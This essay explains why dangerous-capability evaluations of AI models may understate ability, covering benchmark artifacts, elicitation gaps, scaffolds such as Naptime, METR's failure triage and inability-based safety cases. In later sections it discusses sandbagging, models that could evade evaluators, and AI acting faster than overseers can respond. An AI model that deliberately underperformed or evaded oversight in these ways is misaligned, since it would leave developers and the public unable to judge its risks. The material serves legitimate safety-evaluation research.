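# Why dangerous-capability evaluations can understate what an AI model can do

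## From inflated language benchmarks to tests for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. Companies that build large language models run these tests before releasing a new one, and government institutes and a few independent groups run them too. (A language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict how text continues; current ones also write code and operate other software.) A high score can delay a release or lead to extra protections, and a low score is part of the case for releasing the model.

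A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers prompted it poorly, gave it no tools or stopped it too soon, and that someone more patient would get more out of it. The worry that scores are too low is fairly new. For years, researchers who tested language models were embarrassed by inflated scores.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that lets researchers compare systems. One of the most influential benchmarks for English is *GLUE* (General Language Understanding Evaluation), introduced by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018). It combined nine existing tasks, such as judging whether one sentence paraphrases another or whether a film review is favourable, and averaged the results into a single score. Some of the tasks came with little training data, which was meant to favour models that carry general knowledge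 from one task to another. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how researchers soon came to treat GLUE and its successor as general markers of the field's progress.

Scores on GLUE rose quickly, from 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT model to 80.2 for Google's BERT. To find out how much room for improvement remained, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowd workers brief instructions and 20 examples for each task, and measured a human average of 87.1. They called this a conservative estimate because the workers were not experts. By early July 2019, about fifteen months after GLUE was released, a newer model had scored 88.4.

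By then, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) had already introduced a replacement with eight tasks, including the two hardest from GLUE. The best baseline, a version of BERT with additional training, scored 71.5 against a human estimate of 89.8, and the team expected the gaps to be hard to close. The overall gap closed in about twenty months. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that Microsoft's model of that name scored 89.9 on December 29, 2020, and that a combination of several copies reached 90.3 a week later.

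"Human level" was a generous description of this result. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out that the model had passed the human average without passing people on every task. The system that scored 90.3 beat the human estimate on only three of the eight tasks. The human estimates were also shaky. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), the estimate for a SuperGLUE task on logical inference came from a majority vote of five workers on 100 sampled items.

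### Clues that had nothing to do with understanding

A more serious problem had surfaced in natural language inference before any model passed the human baseline. In this task, a model reads one sentence (the premise) and decides whether a second (the hypothesis) must be true, might be true or cannot be true. GLUE included MultiNLI, a large dataset of such sentence pairs. Researchers built both MultiNLI and an older dataset, SNLI, by showing crowd workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis for each of the three answers.

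Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple program to predict the answer from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. The program looks only at which words and word pairs occur in a text. If the data had measured inference, it should have done little better than always choosing the most common answer, which gets about 34% on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI. It got 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets.

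The clues came from the workers' habits. The SNLI guidelines gave a sample premise about two dogs running through a field, with a true hypothesis that mentioned animals outdoors and an undecided one that had puppies running to catch a stick. Workers seem to have followed these examples. "Animal" and "outdoors" became signs of a true hypothesis, a stated purpose became a sign of an undecided one, and words such as "nobody" and "never" became signs of a contradiction. The team called these signs annotation artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found artifacts in hypotheses written by language models.

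To check whether full inference models relied on the same clues, Gururangan's team split each test set into easy items, which the premise-blind program had got right, and hard items, which it had got wrong. The strongest of three inference models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI it scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. The overall scores were therefore inflated, but 72.7% is still about twice what guessing would give. It is hard to tell how much of the performance on hard items was real inference, since those items may contain subtler clues.

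*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined a specific shortcut. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge. A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by applying the crude rule that a hypothesis follows whenever all its words appear in the premise. The MultiNLI training set did little to discourage this rule, because 2,158 of its examples fitted the rule and only 261 went against it.

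Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half, so a model that depends on it will do very well on the first half and very badly on the second. After training on MultiNLI, BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. Its accuracy on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, was as follows.

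| Rule | Pair on which the rule fails | Rule right | Rule wrong | Rule wrong, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything built from the premise's words follows | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% | 100% |
| Any unbroken stretch of the premise follows | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% | 100% |
| Any complete clause or phrase in the premise follows | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% | 100% |

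People found HANS harder than MultiNLI too. Crowd workers averaged 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone does not explain BERT's lopsided result.

The last column shows that the same BERT design went, surprisingly, from near-total failure to a perfect score after McCoy's team added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, enlarging it by about 8%. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the templates. When the team left certain sentence types out of the extra data, BERT handled some of them well and still scored zero on others. Even so, the original failure had much more to do with what MultiNLI had taught the model than with what the model could learn, which suggests that a failed test may prove little.

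### Bowman's warning about underclaiming

Samuel Bowman co-wrote GLUE, SuperGLUE and the paper on annotation artifacts, and so did much to expose inflated scores. A few years later, in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that researchers had overcorrected and begun to describe their best systems as less capable than they were, and that this did harm of its own.

Some of the cases involve outdated evidence. In 2017 two researchers showed that adding distracting sentences to a passage made reading-comprehension systems perform much worse; the best system they studied scored 39 out of 100 on one version of their test. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on it, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman also randomly selected ten papers that analysed pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model more recent than summer 2019,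 and five studied only BERT. Newer models can do much better. On SuperGLUE's pronoun-resolution task, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa reached 96%.

Researchers also build some test sets by collecting items that a particular model gets wrong. That model will score zero on them however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on such sets are meaningless as measures of ability.

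Bowman argues that understating what models can do matters outside the field, first because it damages researchers' credibility. A company that can see its system working has no reason to trust a researcher who insists that it understands nothing, and will probably ignore the same researcher's next warning, which may be about real harm. Bowman also warns that governments and researchers can't prepare for powerful systems if the people who measure them keep reporting that they are weak. The paper proposes that authors who report a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a model like it. Bowman deliberately asks for no matching rule for successes, arguing that developers carry successes over from one generation of models to the next and have no such reason to reproduce failures.

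A handful of cases and a sample of ten papers can't show how common underclaiming was, and Bowman added that hype remained a real problem. But it seems hard to dispute the narrower claim that a reported failure applies to a particular model in a particular test and goes out of date.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

By 2023, what models could do had become a question of public safety. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test for abilities such as offensive hacking and skilled manipulation, and use the results to inform decisions about training, release and security. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question as what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish. The answer depends on the actor, because an explanation of uranium enrichment does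 little for someone without centrifuges but may be more useful to a state that has them.

Some tests for dangerous abilities are question sets on hazardous knowledge, similar to the older benchmarks. Others check whether the model can do a practical job, such as exploiting a flaw in a piece of software. Developers also bring in experts to probe a model by hand, or run uplift studies, which compare how people do on a dangerous task with and without the model's help. *FUSE* (2026) lists the main producers of such results: developers, who publish theirs in documents called system cards; the research organisation METR, which sets models realistic autonomous tasks; and academic groups. Government bodies have started to write guidance on running these tests. In early 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, released a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which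 acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". That July NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, published advice for outside evaluators, including on elicitation.

Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to perform as well as it can. Suppose the task is to break into a practice server. The testers write a prompt, the instruction that starts the model off. A model on its own only produces text, so they put it inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. They also set a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write during one attempt (a token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one). They may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples or rewards, perhaps so that it stops refusing to carry out attacks. The testers make all these choices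 before they have a score, and CSIS notes that results vary substantially with such choices.

A developer's safety policy determines how it uses the score. Most large developers have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger protections. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to agree on the threshold while they design the test, so that nobody argues about it after seeing the results. Google DeepMind's policy allows a model's external release only after the company has assessed it against such levels and found the result acceptable. It is not always easy for outsiders to see how test results affect decisions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined the company's written argument that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, and the reviewers could not tell whether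 that argument had influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows the whole process. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a threshold that covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the testing that followed. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit writing. The testers worried about contamination, meaning that test questions or answers might have been in the training data, so they built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor. Experts then watched Astra break out of a hardened browser. OpenAI declared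 the threshold met, held back parts of the release while it strengthened its safeguards, and released the model on September 3.

Most models are judged to fall below the thresholds, and that judgment rests on what they failed to do. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach the company's higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, reports Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic has acknowledged that such conclusions are delicate. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* placed the earlier Opus 4.6 below a threshold for automated AI research, but cautioned about how confidently anyone could rule that threshold out.

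A GLUE score supported a claim of progress, and the risky error was a score that was too high, because someone might then rely on software that did not understand what it read. A hazard score below a threshold supports a claim of safety, so the riskier error is a score that is too low. A score that is too high leads the developer to take unnecessary precautions, but one that is too low leads it to release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has guarded against. Someone looking for that ability may be the first to discover it.

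## What success and failure on a test can show

How much a low score proves depends on what it means for a model to be able to do something. Psychologists faced this problem before language models existed, because infants and chimpanzees can't explain why they failed a test.

### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the knowledge or capacity a person has, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who slips and says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers neglect this distinction when they compare people with machines, and described two cases in which it changed how psychologists interpreted a failure.

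Infants drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about the fall. They may know that unsupported objects fall but have poor control of their hands. So psychologists staged puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

A chimpanzee that grows up among English speakers never learns to speak, perhaps only because it has the wrong vocal tract. To test for language without speech, researchers had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but still never learned the grammar. This made it much safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, because the researchers had removed the most obvious alternative explanation for the failure.

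The distinction applies to successes as well. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) contrasts a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety, and observes that people who study language models worry almost exclusively about the first case. But models can also fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. It may be unable to answer a test in the required format and still assign a higher probability to the right answer.

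### A definition of capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Their full definition separates the model, meaning the trained network itself, from its background conditions, such as the prompt and the method for choosing each next word. A model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions and across many instances of the task, its output reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task.

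Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural check for whether a model is "trying" to do a task, a term that here implies nothing about intentions. The output should change when an evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it will answer 58 when the 23 becomes 24, and it will still answer 57 when the question becomes "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to answer 57 to everything will fail the check, although its first answer was correct. BERT's word-overlap rule fails for the same reason, and Harding and Sharadin use that study as an example of success by coincidence.

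The condition about trying also covers refusals. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines has not tried the task. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it does try. An evaluator who wants to measure ability should therefore discard refusals instead of counting them as failures.

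### Accessible capability

To decide whether a model is safe to release, a developer needs to know what particular people could do with it. Harding and Sharadin leave this question for another paper, but they point out that inexperienced programmers might manage to create malware with a model that could not create it on its own. Accessible capability is the best performance that a specified actor, with stated skills, money and access, could get from the model. It differs between an amateur with a chatbot subscription and an intelligence agency with a stolen copy of the same model.

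Some developers already reason this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy under which elicitation resources should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models".

What a model is capable of can differ from what a user can get it to do. If a model writes a working exploit once in a thousand tries, it lacks the capability by Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires reliability. They defend this requirement with an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text, including a working exploit, but it would be silly to say that it can write exploits. They concede in a footnote, however, that for some harmful abilities a single success may be cause for concern.

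If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a working exploit on each independent try, an attacker who runs it a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. With three thousand tries, the chance is 95%. The attacker also has to recognise the success, which is easy for an exploit because it can be run against a copy of the target, but hard for a toxin recipe because every check means laboratory work. The same one-in-a-thousand rate could therefore amount to a serious accessible capability in one field and almost nothing in another. UNIFORM, which picks each token uniformly at random, is harmless in both fields. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 20-token sequence is about one in 10^94.

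A model may fail however anyone prompts it, then succeed after a day of fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin count the tuned model as a new model, because they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and continuing its training. On their view, the tuned model's success is only indirect evidence about the original. That evidence is stronger if the fine-tuning used very little computation, because a small adjustment is unlikely to have taught the ability from scratch.

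For accessible capability, it hardly matters whether the tuning uncovered the ability or taught it. If the actor can download the model's weights (the numbers set by training), or the developer sells a fine-tuning service, the success counts in full. Otherwise, the actor would have to steal the weights. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites expert opinion that determined states could already do so.

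### Why a success proves more than a failure

By definition, a model has a capability if it succeeds under at least one set of conditions. One successful set-up therefore proves that the model has the capability, but even a hundred failed set-ups don't prove that it lacks it, because the next prompt or scaffold might work. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. They cite a test of exploiting software flaws on which a new scaffold raised the same model's score more than tenfold. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) likewise treats a developer's own result as a lower bound that outsiders with better tools or more computing power can exceed.

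The claim can be stated exactly. Let S(M, e, b) be the score that model M would average over a very large number of attempts with elicitation e (the prompt, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning) and budget b. Let R be the set of all combinations of elicitation and budget that a given actor could reach. The actor's accessible capability is the highest score in that set:

A(M, R) = max S(M, e, b), over all (e, b) in R

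Suppose the testers use one combination, e₀ and b₀. If it belongs to R, the set of combinations the actor could use, then the score S(M, e₀, b₀) cannot exceed A(M, R), the highest score for any combination in R. The difference between these scores is the elicitation gap. When the actor gains skill, money or access, R expands, so the gap grows or stays the same. Under-elicitation means testing with less effort than the actor could apply.

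The inequality depends on several conditions. If the testers use something the actor cannot get, their combination lies outside R and their score may exceed anything the actor could reach. This happens when developers test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. The inequality can also fail because of faulty scoring, for instance when an automatic grader accepts a wrong answer or the model has already seen the right one.

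Measured success rates are also noisy because testers see only a finite number of attempts. Suppose a model's true success rate is 10% and the testers make 20 attempts. They have about a 13% chance of seeing four or more successes, which they would report as a rate of 20% or higher. If they test ten equally good prompts this way and report the best result, the chance of reporting 20% or higher rises to 76%. Running the winning prompt again on fresh attempts removes the bias from picking the best result.

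Barnett and Thiergart write that a success "conclusively establishes" the ability. This is true for the task in the test, provided that the testers scored the success correctly and it was not a coincidence. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that applying the result to real-world tasks involves a further assumption.

Developers who want to release a model, however, need an upper bound on its ability, and in practice they try to get one. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, even defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on how well a model will do in use. One way to reconcile this with Barnett and Thiergart is to give up certainty. In the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, a contributor grants that nobody can prove what a model will never do, and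 proposes estimating a range of likely ability instead. The developer would treat the model as dangerous if the upper end of the 95% range crossed the threshold.

A model's failure on a test is evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to detect the capability if the model had it. Suppose there is a 30% chance beforehand that the model has the capability, and the test never gives a false positive. If the test detects the capability half the time when it is present, a failure lowers the chance to 18%. If it detects the capability 95% of the time, the chance falls to 2%. Years of sign-language lessons were a stronger test in this sense than watching infants drop toys.

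### The inability argument

An inability argument is an argument that a model is safe in some respect because tests show that it cannot do the harmful thing. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out its structure as one way to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a detailed version for cyberattacks. Reduced to essentials, the argument has four premises besides the failed test itself:

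1. The test tasks are needed for the harm, so a model that can't do them can't cause it or help anyone cause it.
2. The testers matched the effort and skill of the people they worry about.
3. The model did not hold back.
4. The result will stay true for as long as the model is in use.

Testers can't ask a model to attack a power grid, so they need safer substitute tasks. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the risk is that a model could help a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The substitute tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Ideally, non-experts and apprentices do the same exercises with only internet search to help them, so that testers know what score would matter.

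According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind argued in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. On that argument, showing that the model lacked either one would be enough to rule out such harm.

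But a model may be able to cause the harm in a way that doesn't require the tested tasks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks the DeepMind case, lists the possibility that an AI system acts faster than its overseers can respond and so doesn't need stealth. The system might also use strategies that have no human counterpart. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model whose training data included genomes might spot biological threats that no expert would think to test for.

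Goemans and colleagues propose that developers start with the easiest attacks. If a model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones, and developers can watch for new kinds of attack after release. This is a good reply as long as what is easy for people is also easy for models, but the objection disputes that. The reply seems strongest for conventional cyberattacks, where past cases show what an attacker needs.

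Barnett and Thiergart are right that no principled method can tell testers when they have got the best out of a model. For misuse, though, testers only have to get more out of it than attackers could, which is easier to judge. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably be more skilled. If someone publishes a better scaffold, both sides can use it. The testers may also have a helpful-only model and the ability to fine-tune, which the terrorists lack.

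The case is much weaker against a state. Goemans and colleagues point out that an intelligence service may own a private collection of software vulnerabilities, and could use it to fine-tune the model better than any outside tester. Barnett and Thiergart note that the abilities of such services are classified, so testers don't know what they have to match. But a state with skilled hackers has little reason to put much work into a model that is worse than they are, unless the model makes attacks far cheaper or allows far more of them. The remaining safeguard is a safety margin, in which the developer sets the threshold well below the dangerous level to allow for ability that the testers missed.

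A model may also fail a test because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) notes that dangerous-capability evaluations assume the model is doing its best. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal reason why watching a model's behaviour can't establish this. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability. Pushing such a model harder does not help, but an evaluator that draws finer distinctions might.

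The usual way to address sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is to train the model on good solutions to tasks like those in the test. Underperforming then increases the model's training error, so training should remove the behaviour. Redwood Research expects this to take few examples because the behaviour is so simple. A model could sandbag selectively, but its scores may look oddly uneven if it holds back on a few tasks, and ordinary training is more likely to correct it if it holds back on many.

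Training a model on demonstrations to bring out an ability works only where people can supply solutions as good as the model's own. Barnett and Thiergart write, "We can't train on examples we don't have." If a model could find a kind of security flaw that no human has discovered, nobody could write the demonstrations needed to elicit that ability. Redwood Research warns that even on familiar tasks, a model may do worse when it imitates people than when it uses its own methods. These limits matter most when the concern is that a model will act on its own, since it might then use abilities that no human tester or attacker had managed to elicit.

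A correct test result can become outdated after a model is released. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that can't help build a biological weapon at release but later works out the missing steps after further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. A better scaffold may also make a model more capable. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the tests as methods improve and withdraw the model if necessary. Goemans and colleagues object that the harm may come before the developer reacts, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model, so the safety margin has to cover every later improvement.

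Clymer and colleagues suggest using easier versions of the dangerous task to measure how far a model is from being dangerous. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, is so far away that better scaffolds would hardly matter. This margin shrinks as models improve, and Clymer and colleagues expect that any system able to automate half of all cognitive work would have some of the abilities these tests measure. OpenAI no longer had this margin with GPT-6 Astra. The reworked DeepMind case relies mainly on safeguards that would contain a capable model, and concedes that many of the objections it lists "would be fatal for an inability argument alone".

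### Deciding under uncertainty

Since the four premises are never certain, a developer has to decide how much doubt to accept. Suppose that failing to protect people from a dangerous model is ten times as bad as adding protections to a harmless one. Let p be the chance that the model is over the threshold. The expected loss is 10 × p without protections and 1 × (1 − p) with them. Adding protections is the better choice when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which happens when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%.

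A developer following this rule would add protections to a model that is probably safe. In the example with a 30% starting chance, the weak test left an 18% chance that the model was dangerous, which is well over the line, and the strong test left 2%. To bring the chance down to 9%, the test would need to catch a dangerous model about 77% of the time.

The 9% figure depends entirely on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is k times as bad, the line is at 1/(k + 1), so a ratio of 100 puts it at about 1%. Acting when the upper end of a 95% range crosses the threshold, with a 5% chance that the true ability lies above that end, implies a ratio of 19. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe, with lower limits for worse outcomes. That limit applies to the catastrophe itself, and a model can be over a threshold without ever causing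 one. Imperfect protections raise the line: if they would prevent only half of the loss, a ratio of ten gives 1/6, or about 17%.

Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in a safety case. This shows how quickly small doubts add up. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of each of the four premises and the doubts are independent. The chance that all four hold is only 66%. If any premise is false, the failed test no longer rules out the danger, though the model may still be safe. If the model would be over the threshold in a quarter of the cases where at least one premise is false, the overall chance is 34% × 25%, or 8.6%, and the developer can just about justify going without protections. If the share is a third, the chance rises to 11%, which is too high to justify going without them.

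## Weak prompts, missing tools and poor scaffolds

An inability argument assumes that the testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could. Much of the work this takes is routine, such as writing a clear prompt, installing the right software, and noticing that a scaffold has cut off half the instructions.

### One task, two set-ups

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests on which every model did poorly. In some of the tasks, the model gets the source code of a small program and has to find an input that will crash it. One of these programs reads a number, then the length of a text, then the text itself. It copies the text into a 32-byte space without checking that it fits, so a longer text spills into the neighbouring memory.

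Meta's prompt contained the whole program and required the model to reply with only the answer and no reasoning. GPT-4 answered with four Bs and a row of As. This resembles a standard overflow attack, but the program reads the first four As as the length. Read as a binary number, they equal 1,094,795,585. Far less text than that follows, so the program prints an error message and exits normally.

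A person would have run the program, seen the error and corrected the length. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, built a scaffold called Naptime that lets a model do the same. It gives the model tools for looking up parts of the code, running Python scripts, watching the program in a debugger and submitting an answer for automatic checking. On this task, a model can reason about the input format, write a script that produces the exact bytes, look at the result and try again, for up to 16 steps. Without Python, it has to convert numbers into bytes unaided, and if it can't see the result and try again, it gets no information about why its first answer failed.

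The prompt matters as well. In another group of tasks, the model has to make a program print a score that is impossible in normal use. Meta's prompt did not mention that this requires exploiting a flaw, and smaller models often failed to realize it. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on these tasks rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, with 20 attempts at each task.

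GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 on those tasks in Meta's paper. With Naptime it scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 with ten. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 0.20, so most of the improvement came from the tools and the loop.

The result for the crash tasks is less clear. The advertised improvement took the score from 0.24, the top score in Meta's paper, to 0.76, but GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.16 in that paper. A more sensitive crash detector doubled this to 0.32 with Meta's prompt unchanged, and a single attempt with Naptime scored 0.36. The scaffold helped mainly in combination with repeated attempts. With 20 attempts, the score was 0.76 with Naptime and 0.42 without it. Some tasks also had an unintended easy solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the 20-attempt scores fell to 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 without it.

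Meta's team had concluded from the models' low scores that they were unlikely to disrupt hacking "in their present states". Glazunov and Brand were also largely unimpressed with the models' usefulness to professionals, but they objected to the method because a test that forbids reasoning and tools could miss a breakthrough when one came.

### Sorting the failures

When a run fails, testers have to work out whether the model or the set-up caused it. METR has published guidelines that sort failures into three kinds.

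A spurious failure has little to do with a model's ability and has an easy fix that works on almost any task. For example, a bug in the scaffold might cut off the end of the task instructions. METR also counts refusals as spurious failures, because a little fine-tuning usually removes them. Testers should fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

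A real failure has no obvious fix, such as a model misunderstanding a difficult technical concept. Testers should try to overcome these failures on a separate set of practice tasks, then accept any that remain in the final test.

A tradeoff is a failure with an easy fix in one setting that would cause trouble in another. Suppose an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens before finishing. Telling it to hurry would help on this task but cause careless mistakes on others. Testers may fix a tradeoff during the test, as they would a spurious failure, or work on it with the practice tasks and treat any remaining failures as real.

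The line between spurious and real failures is not always clear. METR suggests that a behavioural failure is probably spurious if an attentive person without subject expertise could spot and correct it, and if it keeps happening in the same direction. A model that always assumes a human will finish the job fits this description, but one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will take does not, because its errors vary in direction.

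Suppose testers run an agent 20 times on a practice break-in. It succeeds six times, for a score of 30%. They then read the transcripts of the 14 failures.

| Cause of failure | Kind | Runs | What the testers do | New successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold cut off the instructions | Spurious | 3 | Fix the bug and run again | 2 |
| Scorer rejected a correct answer | Spurious | 1 | Count as a success | 1 |
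| Agent stopped to wait for a human's approval | Spurious | 2 | Add a line to the prompt and run again | 1 |
| Agent spent its tokens on checking | Tradeoff | 3 | Leave as failures | 0 |
| Agent misunderstood the encryption | Real | 5 | Leave as failures | 0 |

The score is now 10 out of 20, or 50%. If the testers had counted every spurious failure as a success, which METR also allows, it would be 60%, and if they had done the same with the tradeoffs, 75%. If the threshold were 40%, the first score would have put the model on the safe side and all the others on the dangerous side. Twenty runs is also a small sample, so ten successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

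A similar error occurred during the work for METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). The scoring code disqualified some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR had to re-score those runs.

Repairing only the failed runs biases the score slightly upward, because runs that succeeded by luck are not repeated. METR accepts this bias. Its guidelines give testers some discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat, but testers may not use it to lower the total.

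METR calls its recommendations "informed and reasoned guesses", and when it published them it had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as described. The label "real" deserves the most suspicion because METR acknowledges that such a failure may come from a scaffold that isn't sophisticated enough, so testers may apply the label only because they ran out of ideas.

### The first estimates of the gain

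Ten-percentage-point improvements on two different tests are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a technique such as better prompting raises the score of a model trained with computation C. If reaching the new score without the technique would have taken training computation C′, the gain is C′/C.

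Toolformer, for instance, is a fairly small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Fine-tuning it to use tools therefore helped more on those benchmarks than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other techniques.

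| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, less elsewhere | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on question answering | Unchanged |
| An agent that delegates to copies of itself and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times |
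| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |

Where fine-tuning was used, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The computation to train GPT-4 alone cost an estimated $50 million, so few organisations could afford to train a model like it, but many could afford to improve one.

These numbers are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from other people's published results, which often gave them only a lower bound. A gain of 20 on arithmetic from adding a calculator means that the model improved at arithmetic as much as it would have with 20 times the training, not that it improved that much at everything. Developers have since built several of the techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and tool use, into the models themselves, so testers can no longer expect the same gains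 from adding them.

A 2024 METR experiment suggests that developers were already getting much of the gain. It tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as setting up a web server, repairing a broken one or answering research questions. In a simple scaffold with tools for typing commands and running Python, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. After OpenAI's post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools, it succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold. This increase was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

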